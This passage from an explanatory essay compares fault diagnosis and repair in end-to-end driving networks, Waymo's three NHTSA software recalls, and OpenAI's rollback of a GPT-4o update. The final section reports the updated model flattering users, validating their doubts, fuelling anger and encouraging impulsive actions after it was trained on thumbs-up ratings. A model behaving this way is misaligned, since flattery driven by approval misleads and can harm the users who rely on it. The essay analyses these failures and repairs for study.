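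Other recent designs omit the map. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) presents a network that compresses images taken by all its cameras at several moments into a small set of learned tokens with no imposed geometry. This reduces the computation needed to process many cameras but removes a layout that a person could check against the street.

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) compresses the camera views in a similar way and puts the readable part near the end. The network proposes several paths and scores each one separately for qualities such as safety and efficiency. Suppose path A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for efficiency, and path B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the system adds the scores, it picks B, by 1.6 to 1.4. If safety counts three times as much, it picks A, by 3.2 to 3.0. An engineer could change the car's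 priorities this way without retraining anything. But the scores are predictions, so a path that wrongly gets a high safety score would also benefit from the change.

Waymo's mixed design uses a fast component to combine camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to reason about unusual scenes. Waymo (2026) calls this "thinking fast and slow". *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), by the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, includes a diagram with written rationales among the readable outputs. Another component, the world decoder, produces both the car's actions and predictions about other road users, so an engineer can compare what the system predicted with what it did. The diagram shows these two outputs side by side, which does not establish that a displayed prediction was the reason for the action.

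### A repair in a regulator's files

Waymo has also had to describe its faults to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The agency opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo then recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The recall file, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), contains the company's account, not the findings of an independent inspection.

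Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, the system began to classify some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way. Those cars drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knows of no resulting collisions, but its cars received 12 citations.

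The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company installed a correction in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo traced the fault to a change in prediction, but the correction it describes changes priorities, which planning normally handles. The priorities may have been wrong all along without the old prediction method exposing the error, in which case the engineers corrected the faulty part. Alternatively, the new method may have wrongly predicted that the bus was waiting to move. The new priorities would then compensate for that bad prediction, but the prediction method could still cause mistakes around other vehicles.

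The file identifies the behaviour that Waymo corrected, but not which part of the software it changed. Waymo lists the affected component as its entire fifth-generation driving software and doesn't specify whether engineers rewrote a rule, retrained a network or did both. The same update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations couldn't be attributed to one change.

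The record is also too early to show whether the repair lasted. Waymo submitted it on 10 December, about three weeks after the update reached the last car, and the latest citation it lists is from 14 November, during the rollout. NHTSA had demanded that Waymo provide more details of its response by 20 January, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

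Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026, one concerning flooded roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and one concerning construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The table compares all three recalls.

| Recall | Fault | Evidence of where it arose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Cars drove on while the bus was still stopped | It appeared with a new prediction method | Changed priorities, plus other improvements around school buses |
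| Flooded roads, May 2026 | On faster roads, cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping | The car had detected the water | Restrictions on where and when cars drive |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones at speed | Wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone | Changes to recognition, priorities, speed and operations |

The flooded-road case shows that locating a fault doesn't guarantee a quick repair. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Since the car had detected the water, the mistake was probably in how it responded. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from such roads, but it was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Operating restrictions protect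 passengers effectively but don't change the network that made the mistake.

In the construction-zone case, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The remedy improved recognition, changed priorities and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Waymo's public account doesn't separate perception faults from planning faults. Its engineers may know how much each contributed, but a recall report is a legal document and doesn't need that detail. Changing both perception and planning was sensible if a fault in either could put a car among road workers. But because the repair covered several functions, it is a poor example of correcting one part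 and leaving the rest unchanged.

### The rollback of GPT-4o

General language models such as GPT-4o have no distinct stages, such as perception and planning, to which a developer could assign a fault. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and users soon found the model excessively flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually detailed about the training and the company's response.

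Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the text that a developer places before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without altering any weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback replaced the whole updated model, so it wasn't a local repair. Its advantage was that OpenAI already knew how the old version behaved with hundreds of millions of users. But it also removed whatever the update had improved, including changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. A rollback also requires an acceptable earlier version, so it can't fix faults that every version has shared.

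Waymo's school-bus fault had also arrived with a software release, but in October 2025 the company chose to correct the behaviour rather than roll back the release. The correction began to reach cars six weeks after the first known incident, whereas OpenAI started its rollback three days after completing its update.

OpenAI looked for the cause in the training process rather than in the network. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This resembles the heating system's sensor and controller, where testing one change at a time gave the wrong result.

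Even a correct diagnosis of this kind doesn't lead to a local repair. Unlike gradient routing, training on thumbs-up ratings doesn't try to confine its effects to a separate block of weights, so OpenAI had no such block to delete. To remove only those effects, it would have had to repeat the later stages of training without the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine its core training techniques and system prompts.

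OpenAI's tests had missed the model's flattery before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI has since added one that does. The earlier tests would also have missed flattery caused by a change to a single layer.
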